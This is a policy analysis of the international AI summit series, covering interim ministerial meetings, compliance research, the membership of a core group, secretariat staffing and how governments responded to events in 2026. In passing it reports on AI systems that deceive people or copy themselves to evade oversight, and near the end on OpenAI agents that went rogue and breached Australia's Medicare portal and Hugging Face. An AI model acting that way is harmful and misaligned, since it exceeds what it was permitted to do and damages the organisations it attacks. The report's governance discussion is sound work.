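The series has already tried something close to an interim meeting. The UK government first announced the Seoul summit as a "mini virtual summit", and South Korea described it the same way. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Leads Global AI Norm Discussions... Hosts AI Safety Summit*, the two hosts would meet others by video, review what governments had done since Bletchley and discuss the agenda for "the second summit", meaning the French one.

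By April 2024 the plan had grown, and the hosts had renamed the event the AI Seoul Summit, Asia Business Daily reported. South Korea's science ministry had earlier called it the "AI Safety Meeting". The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024) set out a virtual session for leaders, followed by an in-person meeting of digital ministers. Britain put Imran Shafi from the technology ministry and Henry de Zoete from the prime minister's staff in charge of preparations, so it had one person close to the ministers and one close to the leaders.

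On the opening day of the Seoul meeting, Michigan Public (2024) described it as an interim meeting before the full summit in France. But the declaration that leaders adopted that day, published by the Australian government, referred to the France summit as "our third gathering", which made Seoul the second. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that participants at Bletchley had decided to hold summits every six months, but the British documents from November 2023 announce only one smaller virtual meeting and then a full summit in France.

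| | Leaders | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Date and format | 21 May 2024, by video | 22 May 2024, in person in Seoul |
| Chairs | Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk Yeol | Michelle Donelan and Lee Jong-Ho |
| Endorsed by | 10 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| Main text | Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on AI safety science | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Most concrete result | Support for an international network of AI safety institutes | Plan to propose thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit |

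Sixteen companies also made safety commitments at the summit.

The ministers named two kinds of AI ability that could pose severe risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to identify the level at which such abilities would pose a severe risk without further safeguards.

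The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, but the ministers' own wording was weaker. They "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers, and have "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They didn't say who would write or receive the proposals, and the statement governments adopted there contains no thresholds.

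The order of the two days in Seoul didn't help, because the leaders met first and the ministers took up thresholds a day after the people with the most authority had finished. At Bletchley, the wider group had agreed its declaration before the leaders discussed testing. There was no other ministerial meeting in the series in the nearly nine months between Seoul and Paris.

China, Brazil and Ireland are the three Bletchley countries missing from the ministers' statement. The UK government confirmed afterwards that China took part in their discussions on AI safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as main participants, including China but not Brazil or Ireland. The list also omits nine countries that endorsed the statement, so it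 doesn't settle whether Brazil and Ireland attended.

China's case suggests that an interim meeting is better off without a joint declaration. A government can usefully discuss a test it isn't ready to endorse, but once there is a list of signatories, outsiders judge the meeting by who is missing. Ministers could instead publish a record of decisions, listing which governments will apply each one.

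The Seoul summit is encouraging but imperfect evidence for holding a smaller meeting between summits. CSIS reported lower attendance than at Bletchley and saw some merit in the complaint that new topics had diluted the agenda, but it credited the summit with turning the safety institutes into a cooperative effort. The leaders endorsed that cooperation, although the ministers in charge of the institutes could probably have agreed to it themselves. We can't tell how much Seoul would have achieved without leaders, or without a British team that had just organised Bletchley.

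### How the G7 and G20 prepare leaders' texts

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, has used ministers to prepare and follow up its leaders' summits for decades. Finance and foreign ministers accompanied the leaders to the summit until 1997. Governments also created separate meetings for other ministers, including trade ministers in 1982 and environment ministers in 1992 (Warren, 2019, *G7 Environment Ministers' Meetings, Commitments and Compliance, 1992-2018*). Environment ministers met 21 times up to 2018. Sixteen of those meetings took place before that year's summit, mostly one to four months ahead, and five took place after it.

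Usually the host's officials circulate a draft, specialists from each government negotiate it, and ministers deal with the remaining disputes. The ministers then publish their own text. Sherpas, who meet several times a year, decide which parts need the leaders' backing and often reduce them to a sentence welcoming the ministers' work. In the G20, finance ministers and central bank governors prepare economic subjects with their deputies, while sherpas oversee the working groups on most other subjects.

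G20 governments used this route for AI in 2019. At a meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, trade and digital ministers adopted AI principles based on an OECD recommendation. About three weeks later, the leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka without having to negotiate them again.

Some disputes are too political for ministers to settle. In 2023, Russia and China objected to wording on the war in Ukraine, and many G20 ministerial meetings ended with a chair's summary instead of a fully agreed text. The sherpas found acceptable wording only around the start of the leaders' summit in September. More meetings of energy or digital ministers wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because it had nothing to do with their subjects.

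Leaders can also ignore what ministers do. In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI and a reporting framework in which they describe how they follow it. An update to the framework came out in May 2026 on the margins of the G7 digital ministers' meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders didn't mention the process in the texts they adopted a month later in Évian, France. The leaders did address AI in their nine declarations, which included a call for a safer digital space for minors, with measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

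Despite the omission, companies can still use the updated framework, because it is voluntary and doesn't need the leaders' endorsement. But a company that finds the reports burdensome now has one less reason to submit them. Before an AI ministerial meeting, the organisers should ask the sherpas which documents leaders are likely to mention, and make sure that the other documents can work without the leaders' endorsement.

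### Ministerial meetings and kept promises

Researchers linked to the University of Toronto have studied whether governments keep more of their summit promises when ministers meet on the same subject. They select some promises from each summit and score every member on them about a year later. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise, 0 for partial progress and −1 for failing, which are equivalent to 100%, 50% and 0% on a percentage scale.

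*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson) compared promises with and without a ministerial meeting on the same subject, accounting for economic conditions and the year. *AI for Global Governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) used a larger sample and estimated the chance that a member would keep a promise in full. *Improving G7 Performance on Climate Change* (Warren, 2021) looked only at G7 climate promises.

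| Study | Sample | Result with a ministerial meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Kirton and Rapson | 5,407 scores for 277 G20 promises, 2008–2018 | Compliance 4.4% higher |
| Rapson and Kirton | 7,940 G20 scores, 2008–2021 | Effect of +55% if ministers met before the summit, +49% if after |
| Rapson and Kirton | 5,994 G7 scores, from summits in 1975–2021 | Effect of +30% if ministers met before the summit |
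| Warren | 92 G7 climate promises, 1985–2019 | Average compliance of 77%, against 69% in years without a meeting |

The +55% can't be a rise in probability, so it is less impressive than it looks beside the 4.4%. Rapson and Kirton also report an effect of +166% for G7 promises on social policy, and a promise with the G7's average chance of 62% can't become 166% more likely to be kept. These figures are presumably changes in the odds, which are the chance of keeping a promise divided by the chance of not keeping it. G20 members fully kept 54% of promises, so their odds were 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. Raising those odds by 55% gives 1.82, or a 65% chance. The same method takes the G7's chance from 62% to 68%. A gain of six to eleven percentage points would still be worth having, if the meetings caused it.

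Easier subjects may attract more meetings. G20 members were most likely to keep promises on macroeconomic policy, and finance ministers meet more often than most of their colleagues. Even within a subject, governments may call ministers together when they already intend to act. The result for meetings held after a summit fits this explanation, since such a meeting can't improve the wording of a promise leaders have already made. It could also mean following up works. Kokotsis, in *G7 France*, a 2026 collection for the Évian summit, wanted leaders to call energy ministers together again after the summit, in addition to two ad hoc meetings in March. The data can't separate these explanations. Kirton and Rapson warn against treating their results as definitely causal, and the models in both studies explain only about 7–8% of the variation in compliance.

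Another problem with Warren's comparison is that some of the eight-point gap is probably just improvement over time. G7 members' average compliance with climate promises rose from 54% for the late 1980s to 80% for recent summits. Environment ministers didn't start meeting until 1992, so the weak early years all count as years without a meeting. The climate chapter of *G7 France* still reports about 10% higher compliance in years with a meeting. But compliance fell from 91% for 2023 to 50% for 2024, even though climate and environment ministers met in Turin in April 2024.

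Ministers don't reliably keep their own promises either. Warren put G7 environment ministers' compliance at 51%, based on 35 of their 518 promises. That figure averages yearly scores, so two promises from 1997 count as much as 17 from 2016. Weighting each promise equally gives 57%. Some of the 2017 scores were interim, so the final result may have been different.

These studies are consistent with a modest benefit from ministerial meetings, but they don't establish one. For AI, the better argument for holding them is still that ministers control the budgets and the institutes. The record on digital subjects adds little guidance. G7 members had much better odds of keeping digital promises than most other promises, but G20 members had only slightly better odds.

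### A mandate for one day

At the annual summit, leaders could give ministers a mandate with four tasks:

1. **Review progress.** Each government reports in writing two weeks before the meeting. Ministers discuss only the promises that are late or in doubt.
2. **Settle listed disputes.** Ministers choose between the options that experts have sent them, on no more than three questions.
3. **Adopt technical documents.** Ministers approve test methods and similar documents in their own right. These apply to the governments that accept them, without waiting for the leaders.
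4. **Refer decisions to leaders.** Ministers send the sherpas at most three decisions that need a head of government, each with a proposed sentence and any remaining objection.

For the cyberattack test, ministers would first hear which institutes had the staff and computing power governments had promised. They might then choose ten attempts for most models and fifty for the most capable, agree on who pays, and adopt the method. They would leave only one decision to the leaders, which is whether governments must warn each other about an alarming result.

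Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel and colleagues suggested that governments use it to report on their national safety work. Putting such reports in writing would save time at the interim meeting. If 16 members each gave a five-minute opening statement in all four parts of the meeting, the statements would take 5 hours and 20 minutes, leaving 40 minutes of a six-hour day for decisions. With written statements, ministers could spend an hour on late promises, 75 minutes on each of three disputes, and the remaining 75 minutes on documents and referrals.

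The limit of three referrals protects the leaders' time. Research doesn't show that governments are more likely to keep a shorter list of promises. A 2026 review by the G20 Research Group treats the question as unresolved, and Kirton and Rapson found slightly higher compliance when leaders made more promises on the same subject.

Ministers should also debate how firmly to word each promise. In that study, compliance was about 12% higher for promises with firm words such as "pledge" than for those with weak ones such as "support". Governments probably choose firm words when they already mean to act, so changing the verb alone may do little. But if a minister refuses to replace "plan to" with "will", the others learn before the summit that the government may not intend to act.

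Ministers should set deadlines for their promises, even though Kirton and Rapson found about 15% lower compliance for promises with a specific date. They suggest that a date makes a promise harder to keep. But without a date, a government can describe a promise as "in progress" for years, and nobody can say that it is late.

### How the meeting goes wrong

Seoul's organisers turned a small follow-up meeting into a second summit through a series of reasonable additions. They gave the leaders their own declaration and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. South Korea's foreign ministry also held an AI Global Forum in the same place on the day the ministers met. An interim meeting's host can prevent much of this growth by not inviting leaders and by leaving exhibitions and company announcements to the annual summit. A government that wants to be seen leading on AI may dislike losing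 the publicity.

If nobody has prepared any disputes for ministers to settle, they tend to fill the day by restating what their governments agreed last time. The Seoul Ministerial Statement has 17 numbered paragraphs after its preamble, and ministers set themselves a task with a deadline in only one of them, on thresholds. Before the meeting, officials could delete every sentence in the draft statement that governments have already agreed elsewhere. If nothing remains, the organisers should cancel the meeting and circulate the progress reports, because ministers who attend an empty meeting are likely to send a deputy to the next one.

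A government may also send the wrong ministry. In the United States, the Commerce Department oversees CAISI, the national testing centre. But in June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to CAISI's parent agency. A commerce secretary could promise that CAISI would use a shared test, and CAISI has its own agreements with several companies, but other departments may control the new access scheme.

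China also divides the work between agencies. During Asia-Pacific talks in Shanghai in July 2026, its industry ministry was due to host the meeting of digital and AI ministers, and its internet regulator was due to host a separate forum on AI the next day. Inviting one of them wouldn't necessarily secure the other's agreement.

A delegate's authority to make decisions matters more than their rank. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sent a parliamentary vice-minister to Seoul, and Germany sent a state secretary. Either official may have had full power to decide. A cabinet minister who didn't control the testing institute would have been less useful.

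The invitation should therefore ask for specific powers instead of a job title. Six weeks before the meeting, each government could state in writing who directs its testing institute, who controls access to unreleased models and who would pay for a new test. If these powers are split among three departments, the minister who attends should bring written agreement from the other two. A government that can't get this agreement should still come, but the other governments will know in advance which of its promises they can rely on.

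## Choosing participants, agenda-setters and staff

So far, the host of each AI summit has chosen the guests, set the agenda and supplied most of the staff. This arrangement is harder to rely on for work between summits. Leaders may request work at a summit in one country and receive it a year later in another, where the new host may have invited different governments, chosen another theme and hired staff who have never seen the request.

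### The core group and the wider group

Velasco and colleagues would divide the series into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders and the compatibility of national rules. A core group of countries would run it and attend the interim meetings. Track 2 would cover how advanced AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society, and would include a much wider set of countries. The core group would also choose future hosts and decide the Track 1 agenda, and each host would set the Track 2 agenda.

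They suggest four criteria for the core group, which governments would review periodically: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over developers of the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts, and its existing or planned regulation. Their tentative list has 16 members:

- **Asia-Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea
- **Europe:** the EU, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom
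- **Middle East:** the United Arab Emirates
- **North America:** Canada, the United States

All 16 on the list attended the Bletchley summit, but the list omits the other 13 participants, including Brazil, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland. Velasco and colleagues give no scores or thresholds, so it's hard to tell why Italy qualifies and Israel doesn't. The size of the group also varies greatly with the criterion used. A strict test of computing power might leave only the United States and China, which have about 90% of the capacity in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Counting regulation brings in much of Europe. The EU and five of its member states hold six of the 16 seats, while Africa and Latin America have none.

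Switzerland's absence is awkward because only core members could bid to host a summit. That rule would have excluded Switzerland, the next host, even though Velasco and colleagues want summits held in neutral venues. Kenya's absence matters more for the interim meetings. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and wrote tasks for the network's test of AI agents, so its experts have relevant experience that some of the suggested members may lack.

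The memo's summary would allow companies full membership of Track 1, but a later section makes them observers. Observer status is the better choice because members would choose hosts and sit on the committee that sets the agenda, so a company with full membership could help decide whether governments discuss its own models.

### Two classes of country

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that interim meetings could create a "two-tiered system". Governments outside the core group would hear about new dangers later and have less time to influence the response. They might also see the group as a small club of rich countries making rules for everyone else.

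The main argument for a small group is that it can reach agreement more easily. Chatham House, a London think tank, made a similar argument about the New Delhi summit, which it called "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". It recommended developing solutions in smaller settings, then using large gatherings to spread them. However, the smaller settings would include scientists and civil society as well as governments.

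Velasco and colleagues also argue that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with broader AI issues. This is less convincing, since the UN counts 118 countries that are not engaged in major discussions on AI governance. The UN's Global Dialogue now gives all of them a place to speak, but it can't change what a core group decides elsewhere.

Organisers could respond to the objection by publishing the criteria, reserving seats for regions, publishing reports, and letting more countries join over time.

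Published criteria would make it harder for a host to reward its friends. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions about the Geneva summit, in which contributors repeatedly asked for transparency about the agenda, the choice of participants and the use of their input. The sample wasn't representative, but the request is reasonable. However, governments can write criteria to fit a list they have already chosen. A better criterion would be one that an outsider can meet and others can check, such as having run AI models in a recent joint test. That could exclude Canada, since the network's reports record no model runs by its institute, and existing members may not accept a rule that could remove them.

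Regional seats would give excluded countries a say in the discussions. Adding one seat each for Africa and Latin America would expand the group to 18 and cut discussion time at the two-day expert meeting described earlier from four hours to three, which is acceptable. Representation is the harder problem, because a Kenyan official can't speak for the rest of Africa without asking the other governments. The African Union, a G20 member since 2023, could coordinate a position, but it would need the papers earlier than a single government, for which three weeks might be enough.

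Open reports are cheap, but they only provide information. To give outsiders some influence, organisers would have to publish the report and invite comments while sherpas can still change the summit text. The report would still have to omit details that could help an attacker, so governments outside the group would know less than those inside.

The fourth response, a route to membership, has a precedent in finance. In 1999 the G7 created the Financial Stability Forum, where officials from a small group of mostly rich economies discussed risks to the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, G20 leaders replaced it with the Financial Stability Board and admitted the G20 countries that had not been members, including Brazil, China and India. The board also has regional groups that connect its members with about 70 other jurisdictions. A technical group can therefore expand without becoming universal.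 But this one expanded only after a global crisis, and the new members were large economies that the existing members could hardly ignore.

Regional seats and a route to membership are the strongest of the four responses because they change who takes part. But none of the four makes the countries equal, so the core group should also accept the earlier proposal that its interim decisions apply only to the governments that attend.

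### Keeping a subject on the agenda when the host changes

Work on the common cyberattack test from the earlier example would have to continue through two changes of host, because leaders would request the test at one summit, receive it by the next and ask at the third whether anyone had used it.

If the host alone controls the agenda, a subject stays on it only if each new host wants it there. At the New Delhi summit, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider said his government had "not yet decided about the focus" of the next one (*From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). The government settled the strategic direction on 12 August, nearly six months later (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Experts working during those months could not have known whether the next summit would use their results.

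Domestic politics adds to the uncertainty. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, wants international governance of AI to be "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that members of all parliamentary groups wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. In November the government rejected a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). When the host has control, a dispute in its parliament can determine whether a year of work by other countries' experts is wasted.

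A troika would make the subject less dependent on one government. Before Geneva, its members would be India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. After Geneva, India would leave and the following host would join, so two of the three governments would still know why the experts had started their work. But a troika works only if the next host is known early. Swiss officials have said that Japan is also interested in hosting a later summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, but interest alone wouldn't give Japan a seat. None of the first three members belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so they would know what the leaders had asked for but might not have the expertise to judge the answer.

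For the agenda, Velasco and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement called "coordinated succession", in which three consecutive hosts agree on a shared programme. They take the idea from the EU, where three governments that each chair for six months plan their 18 months of work together. The AI summits would need a longer programme, because one agreed in New Delhi would have to last at least 22 months to reach the third host's summit in the Emirates.

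A steering committee drawn from the core group would provide more continuity, because most of its members would stay when the host changed. It would also include governments that run tests. However, 16 members may take a long time to agree. Velasco and colleagues would also let the core group decide the Track 1 agenda but leave each host with "final authority" over its summit's results. A host could therefore leave the cyberattack test out of the declaration even if the committee had put it on the agenda.

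France had a steering committee for the Paris summit, led by its envoy, Anne Bouverot. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, an account by a committee member, describes regular consultations with working groups and open calls for ideas on five themes. This is a good precedent for taking advice widely, but the committee advised a single host about a single summit, so it doesn't show whether a committee can keep a subject on the agenda when the host changes.

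A multi-year plan would preserve the request in writing if it names the question, the date the answer is due and the people who will receive the answer. "Continue work on safety" would be too vague to hold anyone to. Even a precise plan can go out of date, and someone has to remind a new host that it exists.

The best arrangement would combine a short multi-year plan with a troika and one default rule. Under that rule, any question that leaders have sent to experts would go on the next summit's agenda unless the core group agreed to drop it. The UN climate talks carry over unfinished items in a similar way. A host could still add its own subjects. Without a treaty, it could also break the rule, but it would have to explain why to the other governments.

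### The staff and where to put them

When a host's team disbands, other people may still have the final texts, but they are less likely to know why experts rejected an option, which phrase another government refused to accept, or whom to call in Beijing or Nairobi. To keep this knowledge, Velasco and colleagues favour a small team that stays for several summits over either a host's own team with some help from its predecessor and successor or a full permanent secretariat.

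They don't estimate the costs. The table below assumes that each permanent employee costs 200,000 Swiss francs a year, including office space and travel, and that the 16 suggested members share the bill equally. The staff numbers are also only examples.

| Staffing | Annual cost of permanent staff | Neutrality | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's team only | None | Depends on the host | Poor, unless the host prepares a careful handover |
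| Permanent team of six, plus the host's staff | 1.2 million francs, or 75,000 per member | Better if staff come from several countries | Good if their terms overlap |
| Full secretariat of 40 | 8 million francs, or 500,000 per member | Depends on who employs and funds them | Strongest |

A staff of six would be enough to keep the files, send out papers, organise one or two interim meetings and maintain a list of promises. They couldn't do their own tests or research, but the institutes and scientific panels already do that. A staff of forty could do more, but governments would first have to negotiate a budget, a legal status and hiring rules, and those talks could take years and might fail.

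Governments could save money by lending officials to the summit's small staff. But officials who expect to return to their own ministry may avoid offending it. Paying at least the head of the staff from a common budget would reduce that pressure.

The team also needs an employer, and the choice affects which governments would trust it. The OECD is an obvious candidate because it has experienced AI staff and hosts the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that France and Canada launched. Eleven of the 16 suggested core members belong to the OECD. But China, India, Singapore and the Emirates do not, and they include the hosts of the 2026 and 2028 summits. These countries could still take part in particular projects, as India does in the Global Partnership, but they would have little say over the organisation that employs the staff. China might also reasonably worry about who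 else could read the team's files.

All of the countries on the list belong to the UN, and China would probably find a UN secretariat easier to accept. At the New Delhi summit, the Chinese delegation continued to support multilateral governance of AI, according to IAPS. The United States, which rejected "global governance" of AI at the same summit, would probably object. A UN secretariat might also come under pressure to serve all 193 member states equally, which would be fair but would make it hard to work mainly for a core group of 16.

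The Financial Stability Board avoided this choice because its secretariat of a few dozen people is hosted by the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which central banks own. The American and Chinese central banks are both members, so each side already had a stake in the institution. AI has no well-established equivalent. The closest substitute would probably be a small independent team in a neutral country, with a budget and a head approved by the whole core group. Velasco and colleagues warn that a secretariat's host country may influence it, so the core group should also approve the team's work programme.

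### The memo's recommendations after 18 months

In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building a secretariat within six months, with agreed rules on participation, joint planning by hosts and standard handover procedures to follow within a year. In a July 2026 follow-up subtitled "One Year Later", they credited the summit series with growing international participation and with announcing its hosts through 2028, but found that its informal arrangements were limiting its long-term influence on policy.

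The table compares the six original recommendations with that assessment and with what governments have done.

| Recommendation | Adopted by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Core members bid to host, with regional rotation and two years' notice | Partly. The Emirates got about two years' notice and Switzerland 16 months, but both volunteered, and Switzerland isn't on the suggested core list |
| A small team stays for several summits | No |
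| Two tracks, with a core group for advanced AI | No |
| Three hosts plan the agenda together | No, although consecutive hosts cooperate |
| Annual summits with interim meetings | No. The current gap is 16 months, with no interim meeting of governments so far |
| Regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | Informally. For example, Swiss officials planned to present the Geneva summit at a UN event in July 2026 |

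The partial success on hosting is useful because a troika can't work until governments know which country will host next. Naming a host is also the easiest of these reforms, because a country that volunteers gains prestige. A shared secretariat costs money, and a core group requires telling other governments that they are excluded.

Velasco and colleagues now call for "institutional maturity" and again recommend two tracks, a more durable secretariat and coordinated agendas. They also want "complementary technical meetings", so that larger public summits don't displace sustained work on frontier AI. The 2025 summary included ministers, but the new version does not. If Velasco and colleagues left them out deliberately, the new version would be easier to organise and less likely to provoke countries that oppose global governance. However, the experts would have no one who could fund their recommendations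 or order an institute to follow them.

### Geneva as the current case

Switzerland has organised its summit in a familiar way. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations with the foreign and economic departments. The government's delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, coordinates the work. She ran the particle physics laboratory CERN, which depends on cooperation between scientists and governments, from 2016 to 2025. That makes her a good choice for a process that needs both groups. But the government appointed her to deliver the Geneva summit, so someone else would have to continue the work afterwards.

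The government expects the main event to cost around 6 million francs. It allows sponsors to contribute but says they will have no influence on the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes the budget as rather small. On the assumptions above, a permanent team of six would cost a fifth of the main event's expected cost each year. That would be a large extra expense for a host alone, but each government would pay very little if 16 shared it.

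Switzerland has contacts with the hosts before and after it, India and the Emirates. It prepared its offer in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and President Guy Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates (Swissinfo (2026)). The Emirates plans to co-chair the 2027 summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026), but the Swiss government didn't mention a co-chair in its August announcement. It isn't clear how much control the two countries have agreed to share. The Emirates could carry unfinished work into 2028 if it helps write the agenda, but it would learn much less from a ceremonial role.

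The Swiss government also has a programme of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". BAKOM describes them as thematic events and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, meant to start discussions before the summit. One was an industry forum in Bern on 15 September 2026. According to Netzwoche, Rösti said there that the summit's main aim was to present Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI. Another event was a university conference near Lausanne in November on how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI (C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026)).

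Swiss officials have also held consultations. About 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended the Zurich roundtable in April, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). More than 65 joined an online discussion that the Global Network Initiative helped organise.

These events are closer to the public consultations a ministry holds before it drafts a law than to intergovernmental interim meetings. Officials can attend, but not as national delegations with a shared mandate, and no government has to respond to the conclusions. The events can help the Swiss choose subjects and hear from people whom a core group would exclude, but they can't settle a testing method or commit anyone to pay for it.

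Switzerland could still add a real expert meeting to the programme. It could agree on two or three questions with India and the Emirates, invite governments to send people who test AI systems, and have the answers ready early enough for sherpas to use them. At 2,000 francs for each of 50 participants, the meeting would cost 100,000 francs, less than 2% of the main event's budget, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Swiss government would have to want other governments to arrive in Geneva with a technical proposal on advanced AI, which is uncertain given Rösti's preference for minimal international governance.

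## Responding to events between scheduled meetings

An expert meeting before Geneva would help with questions that governments have already noticed. But organisers have to fix its date and agenda in advance, while companies release AI models whenever they are ready. Meeting more often only partly solves this. By the earlier formula, if governments met every six months and closed the agenda a month beforehand, a new problem would wait four months on average for a decision, and up to seven, but some of the problems of 2026 developed faster than that.

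### Three problems from 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Governments therefore had at most ten weeks to agree on a response before the public could use a comparable model.

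By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

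The third problem became public in December. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), dated 5 December, announced that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had been testing unreleased models and told the US government before making the announcement. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

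Suppose the summit series had held meetings every six months after New Delhi, on 16 August 2026 and 16 February 2027, and had closed each agenda a month before the meeting.

| Event | When the affected governments could react | Wait with a meeting every six months | Wait until Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 months | About 14 months |
| Medicare breach | September 2026 | About 5 months | About 9 months |
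| Weaknesses in cryptography | 5 December 2026 | 10 weeks | 6.5 months |

The six-month schedule is clearly better than the real one, but it would have been too slow for Mythos. By 16 August a comparable model had been on general release for more than two months. In the Medicare case, nearly three months may have passed before the Australian government knew it had anything to discuss, and no schedule can shorten that delay.

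### Where governments responded

Governments responded mostly in late September, when many leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the warnings would cover incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet answered.

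The next day a group of leaders and ministers called for control of frontier AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 20 countries and the Commission, and leaders of other countries can still sign. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

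The summit series lacks that last power, but the leaders left most of its details open. They did not say who would measure the thresholds, which states would attend, how soon they would meet or what they could decide. They wanted the institution to build on "existing international mechanisms" but did not name any or mention the AI summits.

The signatories are also a poor match for the summit series. Of the six governments that have hosted or will host a summit, only the United Arab Emirates is on the Finnish list. The list includes half of the 16 core members that Velasco and colleagues suggested, counting the Commission as the EU, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

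On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. France, the Council's president that month, called the meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid reporting and secure channels for warnings, in the same month that Australia learned of the June breach. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which had been the victim of OpenAI's agents, wanted companies to share the full record of what an agent did.

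Four people with quite different interests thus asked for some form of incident reporting, but the governments at the meeting disagreed about what should follow. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Michael Kratsios said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a "clique" in technology and making others take sides. Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus, according to the Chinese news report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, and the news accounts of the meeting mention no decision.

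The United States and China moved faster on their own. By 26 September, six days after Bessent's proposal, both governments had announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). On 11 November, more than six weeks later, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described the channel as something to be created at an upcoming dialogue in Shenzhen. After the Shenzhen trip, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should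 always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

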